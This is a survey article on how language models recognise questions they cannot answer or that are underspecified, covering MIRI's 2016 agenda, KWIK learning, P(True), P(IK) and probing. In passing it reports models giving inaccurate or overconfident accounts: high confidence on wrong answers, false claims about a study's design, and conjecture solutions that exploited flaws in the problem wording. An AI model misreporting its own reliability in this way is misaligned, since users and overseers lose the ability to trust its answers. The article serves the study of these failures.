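# How language models recognize questions they cannot answer and requests that are underspecified

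## The 2016 goal and the terms needed to judge it

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue any text a person gives it. People use these models to answer questions and carry out instructions, but some requests have no single right response. The model may lack the fact, the request may leave out something the answer depends on, or the question may have no answer, for instance because it rests on a mistake. A model that recognizes the problem can abstain, meaning it declines to give a definite answer, or ask the user a clarifying question. Otherwise it may well hallucinate, meaning it presents a false or unsupported statement as fact.

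In 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The paper describes eight research problems whose solutions would help very capable learning systems act as their operators intend. The first is inductive ambiguity identification. A system that learns from examples has to infer a rule from them, and often several rules fit the examples equally well. An inductive ambiguity is a case on which those rules disagree, so the training data don't settle it. Taylor and colleagues wanted reliable ways for a system to detect such cases by itself and ask the user "only when necessary".

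In a MIRI talk the same year, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor gives the example of a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that has learned what a cat is from pictures of house cats and dogs. Those pictures don't settle whether a wild cat counts. The broader concern is that people cannot write down everything they value, so a system that serves them will have to learn what they want from past good and bad outcomes, which will not settle every new case. When the stakes are high, such a system should be able to tell that it is too inexperienced to decide alone.

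### The tank story

Taylor and colleagues illustrate the problem with an old story in which the US army built a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did so well on so little data that the researchers grew suspicious. They found that every picture of a Soviet tank was taken on a sunny day and every picture of an American tank on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to sort pictures by brightness. A better system with the same pictures would recognize that it had no example of a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and ask for clarification.

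This story is a parable and probably never happened. The agenda cites a 1992 text by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, but the passage, as reproduced in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), calls the story a "legend" and describes woods with and without tanks, not Soviet and American vehicles. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions from several decades. In one, the network relies on the angle of the shadows, and in another, on how the film was developed. None leads back to a first-hand source. The reasoning holds even if the story is invented. Taylor and colleagues also pass on a recollection from Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had made microscope slides of different kinds of bug on different days. A classifier told the bugs apart with remarkably high accuracy because the size of the bubbles in the slides changed with the day.

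Asking helps only if the system asks about the right thing. Brightness is a simple rule, so a learner would probably find it early. If the learner assumed this rule was correct, it might show the user pictures of medium brightness to find the cutoff, and the user's replies would only refine the wrong rule. The system has to notice that a different rule fits the same pictures.

### Five tests

Taylor and colleagues did not write a checklist, but their text contains five demands that can serve as tests of any method:

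1. The system notices undecided cases. It should detect inputs whose classification the training data leave heavily under-determined, and notify its operators.
2. It asks only when needed. Otherwise a system could refer everything to a person, which is safe and useless.
3. It eventually makes no serious mistake. The agenda's wording is "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes."
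4. This holds when new data differ from the training data. The Soviets might start disguising their tanks as American ones once they hear about the classifier, much as spammers reword messages to get past filters.
5. It still holds for far more capable systems. A method that works only while the system fails to discover some fact, or to think of some strategy, is no long-term solution.

Taylor and colleagues concede that such guarantees may seem extreme for ordinary uses of machine learning. Conformal prediction, for example, did not meet their third test. This statistical method outputs a set of candidate labels and ensures, under certain assumptions, that the set contains the true label about (say) 95% of the time. An ambiguous input will usually get more than one label, so the method does detect ambiguity in a sense, but they judged it insufficient because a single error could be highly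 undesirable in the settings they had in mind.

According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), the institute reduced its focus on this agenda in 2017 after finding it "less obviously tractable" than its other research, and the researchers working on it moved to other projects. The tests are still usable because they describe success without assuming a method.

### A learner that knows what it knows

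One method that predates the agenda comes close to passing in a small world. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a KWIK learner, named after the title's initials. For each input, the learner must either give an answer or output a special symbol for "I don't know", which in MIRI's setting means "ambiguous". If it gives an answer that is off by more than a small tolerance ε, the entire run fails. If it outputs "ambiguous", it sees the correct answer. Even if an adversary chooses the inputs, the chance of a failed run must stay below a small number δ, and the number of "ambiguous" outputs must stay under a fixed limit.

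The basic algorithm needs a finite list of candidate rules and error-free labels. It goes like this:

1. Keep a list of the rules that fit every label so far.
2. When an input arrives, work out what each rule on the list gives for it.
3. If the rules agree, output that answer.
4. If they disagree, output "ambiguous" and get the correct label from a person.
5. Strike out every rule that gave a different label, and wait for the next input.

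Suppose the tank classifier starts with four rules for counting a picture as "Soviet": the tank is of Soviet make (the make rule), the day is sunny (light), there are trees behind the tank (trees), and the gun points left (gun). These four features always went together in the training pictures, so all four rules fit, but the make rule is the true one.

| New picture | Make | Light | Trees | Gun | Output | Person's label | Rules left |
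|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, sunny, trees, gun right | Soviet | Soviet | Soviet | US | ambiguous | Soviet | make, light, trees |
| Soviet tank, sunny, no trees, gun left | Soviet | Soviet | US | out | ambiguous | Soviet | make, light |
| US tank, sunny, trees, gun left | US | Soviet | out | out | ambiguous | US | make |
| Soviet tank, cloudy, no trees, gun right | Soviet | out | out | out | Soviet | none needed | make |

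The learner asks three questions and then no more. It labels the last picture correctly even though the rules based on light, trees and gun all give the wrong label, and the network in the story would have failed on this kind of picture. Three is also the most questions it could have needed. An "ambiguous" output means that the remaining rules gave at least two different labels. The correct label can match only one of these, so each question eliminates at least one rule, while the true rule always stays. For a list $H$ of $|H|$ rules, the limit is therefore $|H| - 1$ questions. Often the learner will need fewer. For example, if the US tank had come first, its label would have eliminated the light, trees and gun rules together. The learner can also answer before it has found the true rule. With the make and light rules both still on the list, it can safely label a Soviet tank on a sunny day.

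Real labels are noisier than this. In the version that MIRI presented, the true answer is a probability and the person's label is like one toss of a weighted coin, so a single label refutes nothing. The learner then treats a case as ambiguous when the plausible models differ by more than ε. Noise makes asking expensive. To estimate just one unknown probability, the algorithm of Li and colleagues has a limit of

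$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

questions, which comes to about 185 for a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure.

If its assumptions hold, a KWIK learner does well on the first four tests. It flags every input on which the surviving rules disagree, asks a limited number of questions, and is (almost) never wrong when it answers, even if someone chooses the inputs to trip it up. Taylor and colleagues see the trouble in the assumptions, and they name two limits.

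Efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple sets of rules, such as short lists or linear rules with few variables. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, describes a set that looks simple but can require many questions. Exactly one string of $n$ binary digits is positive, all others are negative, and the learner has to find the positive one. Until it turns up, any new string could be the one, so the learner may have to output "ambiguous" $2^n - 1$ times. For 20 digits that is over a million questions. A learner that may make one mistake needs no questions, because it can answer "negative" until it is wrong, and that mistake identifies the positive string. More generally, with a million candidate rules, allowing a single mistake reduces the worst case from 999,999 questions to about 1,400. Asking rarely (test 2) therefore conflicts with never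 being wrong (test 3). A neural network has far too many candidate rules for this algorithm to list, since every possible setting of its internal numbers is one.

The other limit is realizability, the assumption that the true rule is among those the learner considers. If the make rule is removed from the list above and the learner sees the US tank on a sunny day, with trees behind it and its gun pointing left, the light, trees and gun rules all give "Soviet". The learner then gives the wrong answer without asking. Taylor's talk treats this as the realistic situation, since the actual universe will not fit inside any learner's set of hypotheses. Li and colleagues left the case as an open problem. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relaxed the assumption, but Taylor and colleagues considered the number of labels this requires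 a severe limitation. Even for linear rules, the number the user must supply can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Later work on guarantees about when a system will ask takes other approaches.

### How a language model answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The model has no list of rules to compare and no built-in "ambiguous" output. Sampling means picking tokens at random according to their probabilities, so repeated runs can differ. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the more probable tokens. If a model gives three one-token answers probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, those are the odds of drawing each at temperature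 1. At 0.7 they become roughly 81%, 14% and 5%, and near zero the top answer is practically always drawn. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large set of tests of whether models abstain when they should, sampled responses at a temperature of 0.8.

A language model always produces a next token, and it produces "I don't know" only if training has made those tokens probable at that point.

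A good response may not be a direct answer, for three different reasons. The first is that the model lacks a fact. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of asking which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. The question is clear and has an answer, but the subject is so obscure that the model may never have learned the answer.

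A request is underspecified when it leaves out information needed to answer it. Kirichenko and colleagues imagine a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give her dog, which has a prescription for 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The dose would be 50 mg for a 10 kg dog and 150 mg for a 30 kg dog. Medical knowledge alone can't determine which dose is right, but the owner could easily supply the weight.

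Some questions have no answer, such as "In what year did Albert Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?", because he won only one. Questions to which nobody knows the answer are also unanswerable, and Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish these from underspecified ones by whether more detail would help. Adding the dog's weight makes the dose question answerable, but no added detail would help with a question that nobody can answer. Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, use much the same categories and suggest that a model which answers anyway has in effect answered a different question. In the dog example, the model would be giving the dose for an animal whose weight it made up.

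The 2016 remedy of asking a human works for the dog owner's question. It is mostly useless for the television station question, since the user presumably asked because they did not know the answer. The model should look that fact up or abstain. If asked about Einstein's second prize, it should point out the mistake in the question. The problem in the tank story came from the army's training pictures, whereas the dog owner's message would be incomplete however good the training data were.

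Statistics distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that cover some of these cases. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know, as with the television station. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself, which for language models mainly means that a question has several readings or, as with the dog, several possible completions. A false premise fits neither term well. Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can look identical in a model's output, since a model may split its probability evenly between two stations or between two doses. Researchers have therefore looked for formulas that separate them.

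### Calibration and AUROC

Many methods for detecting these problems score each answer, and the system abstains or asks a clarifying question when the score is too low. The score can be the probability of the answer's tokens, a confidence rating that the model generates as text, or the share of sampled answers that agree. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, used all three, measuring agreement across ten samples at temperature 0.7.

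Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often its answers are correct. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers to which it assigns an 80% probability should be correct. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The same measure works for any two groups, such as ambiguous and clear questions.

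A confidence score can be well calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. Yona and colleagues describe a model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. But if it gives ten answers, six right and four wrong, all 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer tie. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 12/24, or 0.5, and the score doesn't help decide which answers to withhold. Another model might also be right six times in ten, but give 80% to five answers, four of them right, and 40% to the other five, two of them right. It is just as well calibrated, but the right answer has the higher score in 12 of the 24 pairs, the same score in 10 and the lower score in 2, so its AUROC is 17/24, about 0.71. A model that gave 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1 but be very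 badly calibrated.

Expected calibration error, the usual summary of miscalibration, groups answers by score and averages the gap between score and accuracy. As *CALIBER* (2026) points out, a model can do well on this measure by giving its average accuracy as the score every time. Miscalibration is also easier to fix than a low AUROC, because the scores can be adjusted afterwards, but no adjustment that keeps their order changes the AUROC. Grimbly tested seven open models on multiple-choice questions and found that the AUROC of their token probabilities was 0.82 in English and 0.60 across 16 African languages, though some of the gap may reflect questions that were harder for the models in those languages. To match its English error rate, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions, and recalibration did not raise that share.

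Yona and colleagues found that published methods mostly reach an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To bring its error rate down to 5% by abstaining, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still loses about 28% of them, and the loss falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95. These are large losses under test 2, and the system still gets one answer in twenty wrong, whereas test 3 allows no serious mistakes.

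## Asking the model how likely its answer is to be right

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. The model answers a question and is then asked, in a second request, how likely its answer is to be correct. This needs no access to the training data and no list of candidate rules, so it works with any model that can follow the request. Its weakness is that the same model produces both the answer and the rating.

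### P(True)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) starts with multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's large models were well calibrated on these when the prompt listed the options with letters and the researchers measured the probability the model gave each letter. An open question has no such list, and the probability of a free-form answer is hard to interpret because the model splits probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

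The researchers first tried replacing one option with "none of the above", so that a model could reject everything on offer. Accuracy and calibration both dropped sharply, and even the largest model picked the new option too rarely. Asking about one answer at a time worked better:

1. The model answers the question, with sampling at temperature 1.
2. The software puts the question and the answer into a new prompt, which asks whether the proposed answer is (A) true or (B) false.
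3. The software reads the probability that the model gives to "(A)". This is P(True).

In a second version, the model sees several of its own samples before it rates one of them. For the question of who was the third US president, the prompt might list James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington, and then ask whether Monroe is right. Monroe seems plausible alone, since he was an early president, but less so when Jefferson is also listed. The list makes the task more like multiple choice, which the models handled well, and repetition of an answer is a hint that it is right. Kadavath and colleagues found that showing the model its samples helped considerably on short answers but less on long ones, such as computer programs and worked solutions to math problems.

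They tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on trivia, arithmetic, predicting the last word of a passage, school math problems and short programming tasks. For the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly near 50% when the prompt had no examples, but reasonably well calibrated when it had 20 worked examples. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Larger models were better at rating their own answers in almost every test.

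These findings are dated in one respect, because they come mostly from base models, which have learned only to continue text. The chatbots people use have had further training.

### Percentages and phrases

A user can also ask the model to write its confidence as a percentage or pick a phrase from a list. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares both methods with P(True). Its seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", stand for evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, so "somewhat high" counts as 0.67.

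| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the provider must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | Question, proposed answer, "true or false?" | Probability of "true" | Token probabilities |
| Percentage | Question, answer, request for a number | A number from 0 to 100, as text | Text only |
| Phrase | Question, answer, list of phrases | A phrase, which the user converts to a number | Text only |

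The last column often determines the choice of method, since many companies don't give customers the token probabilities of their best models. Asking for a percentage also takes little extra compute, because the model can write it in the same reply as the answer. But the percentage is generated text too, so a model may write "95%" because people often write that after an answer they are sure of, regardless of its own token probabilities.

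### Choosing a cut-off

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gives these percentages:

| Stated confidence | 98 | 95 | 95 | 92 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

The result depends on the cut-off below which the system abstains:

| Cut-off | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Errors avoided | Correct answers lost |
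|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 90 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 98 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

A cut-off of 90 seems like a reasonable trade-off, since it avoids three of the four errors and loses two of the six correct answers. The model's stated confidence in the remaining error was 95%, and a cut-off high enough to remove it would lose three more correct answers.

The five answers at 90 or above have an average confidence of 94%, so a user who took the numbers literally would expect about 6% of them to be wrong, but one of the five is wrong. The AUROC is 0.77, which is high enough for the cut-off to be useful, but the user has to choose the cut-off from past answers with known outcomes because the percentages are too high.

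### What later training does to the numbers

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by instruction tuning, which trains it on requests paired with good responses. They often also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues briefly checked an RLHF model and found it badly miscalibrated, but recomputing its probabilities at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. In a choice between two options, that adjustment lowers a probability of 99% to about 86%. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that such a simple adjustment could not fix.

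Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six newer open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. On a large multiple-choice exam, tuning together with the chat format raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, but it also raised the average expected calibration error of the answer probabilities from 0.06 to 0.22. Most of the increase in error came from the tuning.

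Asking for confidence explicitly did not avoid the problem. Averaged over the six models, the calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.29 for P(True), from 0.39 to 0.61 for stated percentages, and from 0.34 to 0.50 for phrases. These errors are so large partly because the researchers asked about all four options for each question. Three of the four are wrong, so a model that rates almost every option highly scores very badly. P(True) still had a lower error than either text-only method in both versions, so users who can only get text are left with the less well-calibrated methods.

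Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer when the chat format marks it as their own rather than the user's. For the same answer, average confidence was 16 percentage points higher when measured with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. The researchers inserted each option in turn rather than letting the models choose, so the label alone made the difference. This suggests a simple remedy for overconfidence, presenting the model's answer as if the user had proposed it and then asking for a rating. In these experiments, doing so lowered the ratings and improved calibration, although *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to evidence that RLHF can make models shift their confidence toward what the user believes.

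Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, go through another kind of training, typically reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on competition mathematics. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy improved by less, and a version of calibration error that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This is to be expected, because the reward gives no credit for expressing doubt. Adding a reward for accurate confidence can undo much of this effect.

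More reasoning doesn't always make self-ratings worse. A 2025 paper by Fu, Conde and colleagues, cited in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that reasoning makes models more confident in their multiple-choice answers even when those answers are wrong. But *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 gave better ratings at its standard and high reasoning settings than at its low one. These results can both be true because training a model to reason is different from letting a trained model reason for longer.

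### Frontier models in 2026

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. Some questions required careful calculation or spatial reasoning, and others asked for an exact word in a well-known book. A quarter were practically unknowable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

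Each model's Brier score is the average squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with a stated 25%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. On the unknowable questions, the better models mostly stated about 25%, as test 1 requires.

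The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as self-knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had stated 82.7% every time, it would have scored 0.143, which is worse than its actual score, so its ratings did carry information about individual questions. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got only 70.5% right but scored 0.105, whereas stating 70.5% every time would have given 0.208. The volunteer was therefore considerably better than the model at telling good answers from bad ones, though this is a single person.

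Models' confidence ratings are less reliable on longer tasks. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six companies' models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents and ran each question three times. With only the relevant documents in the folder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, and 21 of them were wrong. Withholding answers rated below 90% would have caught none of these errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely, and the same cut-off would have caught 8 of its 13 errors but also withheld 18 of its 110 correct answers.

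When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, the six models gave 167 wrong answers with a numerical confidence rating, and 72% of those ratings were 80 or higher. No model abstained, but the test gave no credit for abstaining. The grading program had marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, and a provisional correction lowers the 72% to about 50%. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but many wrong answers still had high ratings.

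In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and then try to settle them. Excluding problems that were already solved or badly stated left 87. The model's average stated chance of success was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, which is a remarkable mathematical result but only about a sixth of the number it had forecast.

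The model was better at ranking the problems than at estimating its chance of solving each one. The AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems that it had rated at 75% or more, against 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would do well to start with the problems it rated highest. The model gave these ratings before attempting the problems, so they are closer to P(IK), a prediction of whether the model knows the answer, than to P(True). It left out every problem it rated below 50%, so the study can't show whether its low ratings were any more accurate.

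### What users of chatbots see

Most people judge a chatbot's answer by how it sounds and never ask for a percentage chance that it is right. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes how Full Fact, a UK fact-checking charity, asks leading models the same questions every day. Fact-checkers score the replies on five criteria, including transparency, which covers whether a reply communicates uncertainty. In a trial earlier in 2026, the models made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims.

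Full Fact published the first results, after ten weeks and 22 questions, in October 2026 as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, and said in the subtitle that chatbots "have a confidence problem". Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Several also gave a single answer, without the necessary caveats, where the rules differ between the four nations of the UK, and such an answer reads just like a correct one. The benchmark tests the answers the public receives, but it can't yield an AUROC because it scores wording rather than numerical confidence.

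Sánchez reports that Fable 5, while helping him prepare his paper, produced accurate tables of results and in the same session made three false claims about how the study worked. He noticed no obvious difference in tone or confidence, and found the false claims only because they were inconsistent with what he knew about the design. This is one anecdote, but many users have less knowledge to check answers against. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* notes that people tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems partly because they overlook signs of error.

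### Whether a model can judge its own answers

If a model has learned something false, it will probably give the false answer and then rate it as true. Showing it more of its own samples may not help. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model whose sampled answers to a math question all agree on the same wrong result. A P(True) prompt listing those samples would repeat the mistake, which looks like confirmation. Kadavath and colleagues also found that models of every size had more trouble judging the answers of larger models than those of smaller ones.

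Using another company's model as the judge only partly helps. In Sánchez's test with the irrelevant documents, the six models tended to fail on the same questions. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.43, where 0 would mean no relationship, and 0.21 after the provisional correction to the grading.

The usual reply is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Kadavath and colleagues found some support for this. The answers that a model rated above 50% were more accurate than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size, so larger models improved at judging relative to answering. The conjecture study contains stronger evidence, although it was designed to measure something else. Before attempting the problems, the model greatly overestimated its chances of success. Afterward, it left 75 of the 87 problems open rather than claim to have solved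 them. Separate copies of the model reviewed each claimed solution before the researchers accepted it, and all nine accepted solutions have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step (some of these proofs take a few geometric facts as given). So the model was apparently good at recognizing failure once it had a proof attempt to examine.

I would expect both sides to be right about different questions.

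How well a model can rate its own answer depends largely on whether the answer contains anything to check. A reader can follow the steps of a proof or a program and find the one that fails. But to judge an answer that only names the television station that first showed *To Serve and Protect*, the model needs the same fact that it lacked when it answered. Self-rating is therefore likely to be weakest on the obscure facts for which users most need a warning.

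Checking an answer also can't reveal that the user meant to ask a different question. Two of the model's other solutions in the conjecture study exploited missing conditions in the written problems. One problem, for instance, allowed a quantity to be zero, which made its equation trivial. The solutions were correct for the problems as written, but the researchers excluded them because they did not settle the intended conjectures. A model that rates its answer only against the wording of a request can correctly give such an answer a high score and still miss that the request was underspecified.

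## Predicting from internal activity whether the model knows

P(True) can be computed only once there is an answer to evaluate. A warning before the answer can be more useful, because the system can then look the fact up or ask someone. It also avoids long reasoning on a problem the model will not solve. This warning has to come from the model's internal activity while it reads the question.

### P(IK)

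Kadavath and colleagues trained their models to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, from the question alone. The labels came from each model's own success rate:

1. The model answers each trivia question 30 times at temperature 1, and a program compares the answers with the correct one.
2. If 20 answers are right and 10 are wrong, the training set gets 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". The prediction that best fits these labels is 20/30, or 67%.
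3. The researchers add a small extra output to the model, called a value head, which turns the internal activity at the last token of the question into a probability. They train the head and the rest of the model together on these labels.

A model can have a high success rate on a question without knowing the answer. For example, a model that picks whole numbers from 1 to 100 at random will be right about three times in four when asked for a composite number (a product of smaller whole numbers) in that range.

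The table shows the results for the largest model. AUROC here measures how well the predictions separate questions that the model gets right more than half the time from the rest. The four training tasks for the last two columns are in the first four rows, so school math was new to both versions.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
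|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Short Python programs | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School math | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

P(IK) was very well calibrated on trivia but often poorly calibrated on new kinds of task. The version trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, for example, but its probabilities were far off. It had learned which internal activity goes with which success rate on trivia questions, and the same activity can go with a different rate on other tasks. Most of its errors on new tasks were underestimates. On the last-word task it gave low scores to almost everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%. Training on more tasks helped, but on school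 math it replaced underconfidence with overconfidence, so a user can't simply correct for a known bias.

P(IK) also rises when the prompt contains relevant information, although training used only questions without added context. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. A system could therefore use P(IK) first to decide whether to search, and then to check whether the search found the answer.

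P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only the other got right. For the second model, the averages were 0.477 and 0.409. Each model's P(IK) therefore contains some information specific to that model, but not much.

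### Linear probes

Since P(IK) training changes the whole model, a good result shows what the model can learn to predict, and not necessarily what it registered before. A probe leaves the model unchanged. Language models process text in layers, and after each layer the model holds a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, the list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

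$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. If a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the probe had weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, the total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability would be about 82%.

To train a probe for correctness, a researcher runs the model on questions with known answers, saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and labels it by whether the model's answer was right. A standard statistical procedure then finds the weights that best predict the labels. The researcher tests the probe on questions not used in training. With different labels, the same procedure can produce a probe for other properties, such as whether a question is ambiguous. This requires access to the model's internals, so a customer who receives only text can't do it.

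A probe can predict whether a model will answer correctly from its activity at the last token of the question, or whether it has answered correctly from its activity at the end of the answer. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) tested the second kind of probe on four open models answering trivia questions. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true when asked to judge it.

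*Stop Before You Fail* (2025) reports that the hidden state at the last token of a problem can indicate whether a reasoning model will be able to solve it, but less accurately for programming than for mathematics. One plausible reason is that a hard math problem often looks hard from the start, while the difficulty of a programming task may appear only after some work.

It can help to probe a model after it has begun reasoning. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe used hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, to predict whether its eventual answer would be right. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, while simple features of the visible text gave 0.515, barely better than chance. But the probe did not beat every text-only method, and a language model fine-tuned to read the text did much better than the simple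 features. Some of what a probe finds may therefore also be recoverable from the text.

### Replacing ten answers with one

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's sampled answers spread over different meanings. It usually requires five to ten extra answers per question. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict the result without the extra answers:

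1. The model answers a question once, always picking the most probable token, and the software saves a hidden state.
2. The model answers ten more times at temperature 1, and the software computes the semantic entropy of these answers.
3. A cut-off divides the questions into those with high and low entropy, and the probe learns to predict the group from the saved hidden state.

Training the probe doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so any collection of questions will do. The sampling happens only during training, and afterward the probe needs a single pass through the model.

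Across several models and four sets of questions, these probes distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95 when applied at the end of a short answer. They did only slightly worse at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

Some of the highest values had a trivial cause. One set contained many yes/no questions, which tend to have low entropy because they allow few different answers, so a probe could do well there just by recognizing this type of question. To test for this, Kossen and colleagues gave a model trivia questions together with a passage that contained the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained with such passages. If it had recognized only the type of question, it would have made the same predictions with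 or without the passage.

When the test questions resembled the training questions, semantic entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness. On unfamiliar sets of questions, their AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher than that of the correctness probes, depending on the model and the length of the answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the outside world. A correctness probe may only learn which subjects the model tends to get right. Sampling ten answers was still more accurate than either probe.

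In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation for the poor transfer. They took fifty questions with right and wrong answers and computed the average difference between the hidden states for the two. This gives a direction, and the further an answer's hidden state lies along it, the more likely the answer is to be right. They did this separately for school science, biology and TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In two of the three models they compared, the three directions were almost at right angles, so an answer's position along one was of little use for predicting its position along another. The science direction also worked for related exam subjects but failed on TruthfulQA. This suggests that the method would struggle with the 2016 agenda's fourth test, which requires a method to keep working when new data differ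 from the training data.

### How much the hidden state adds

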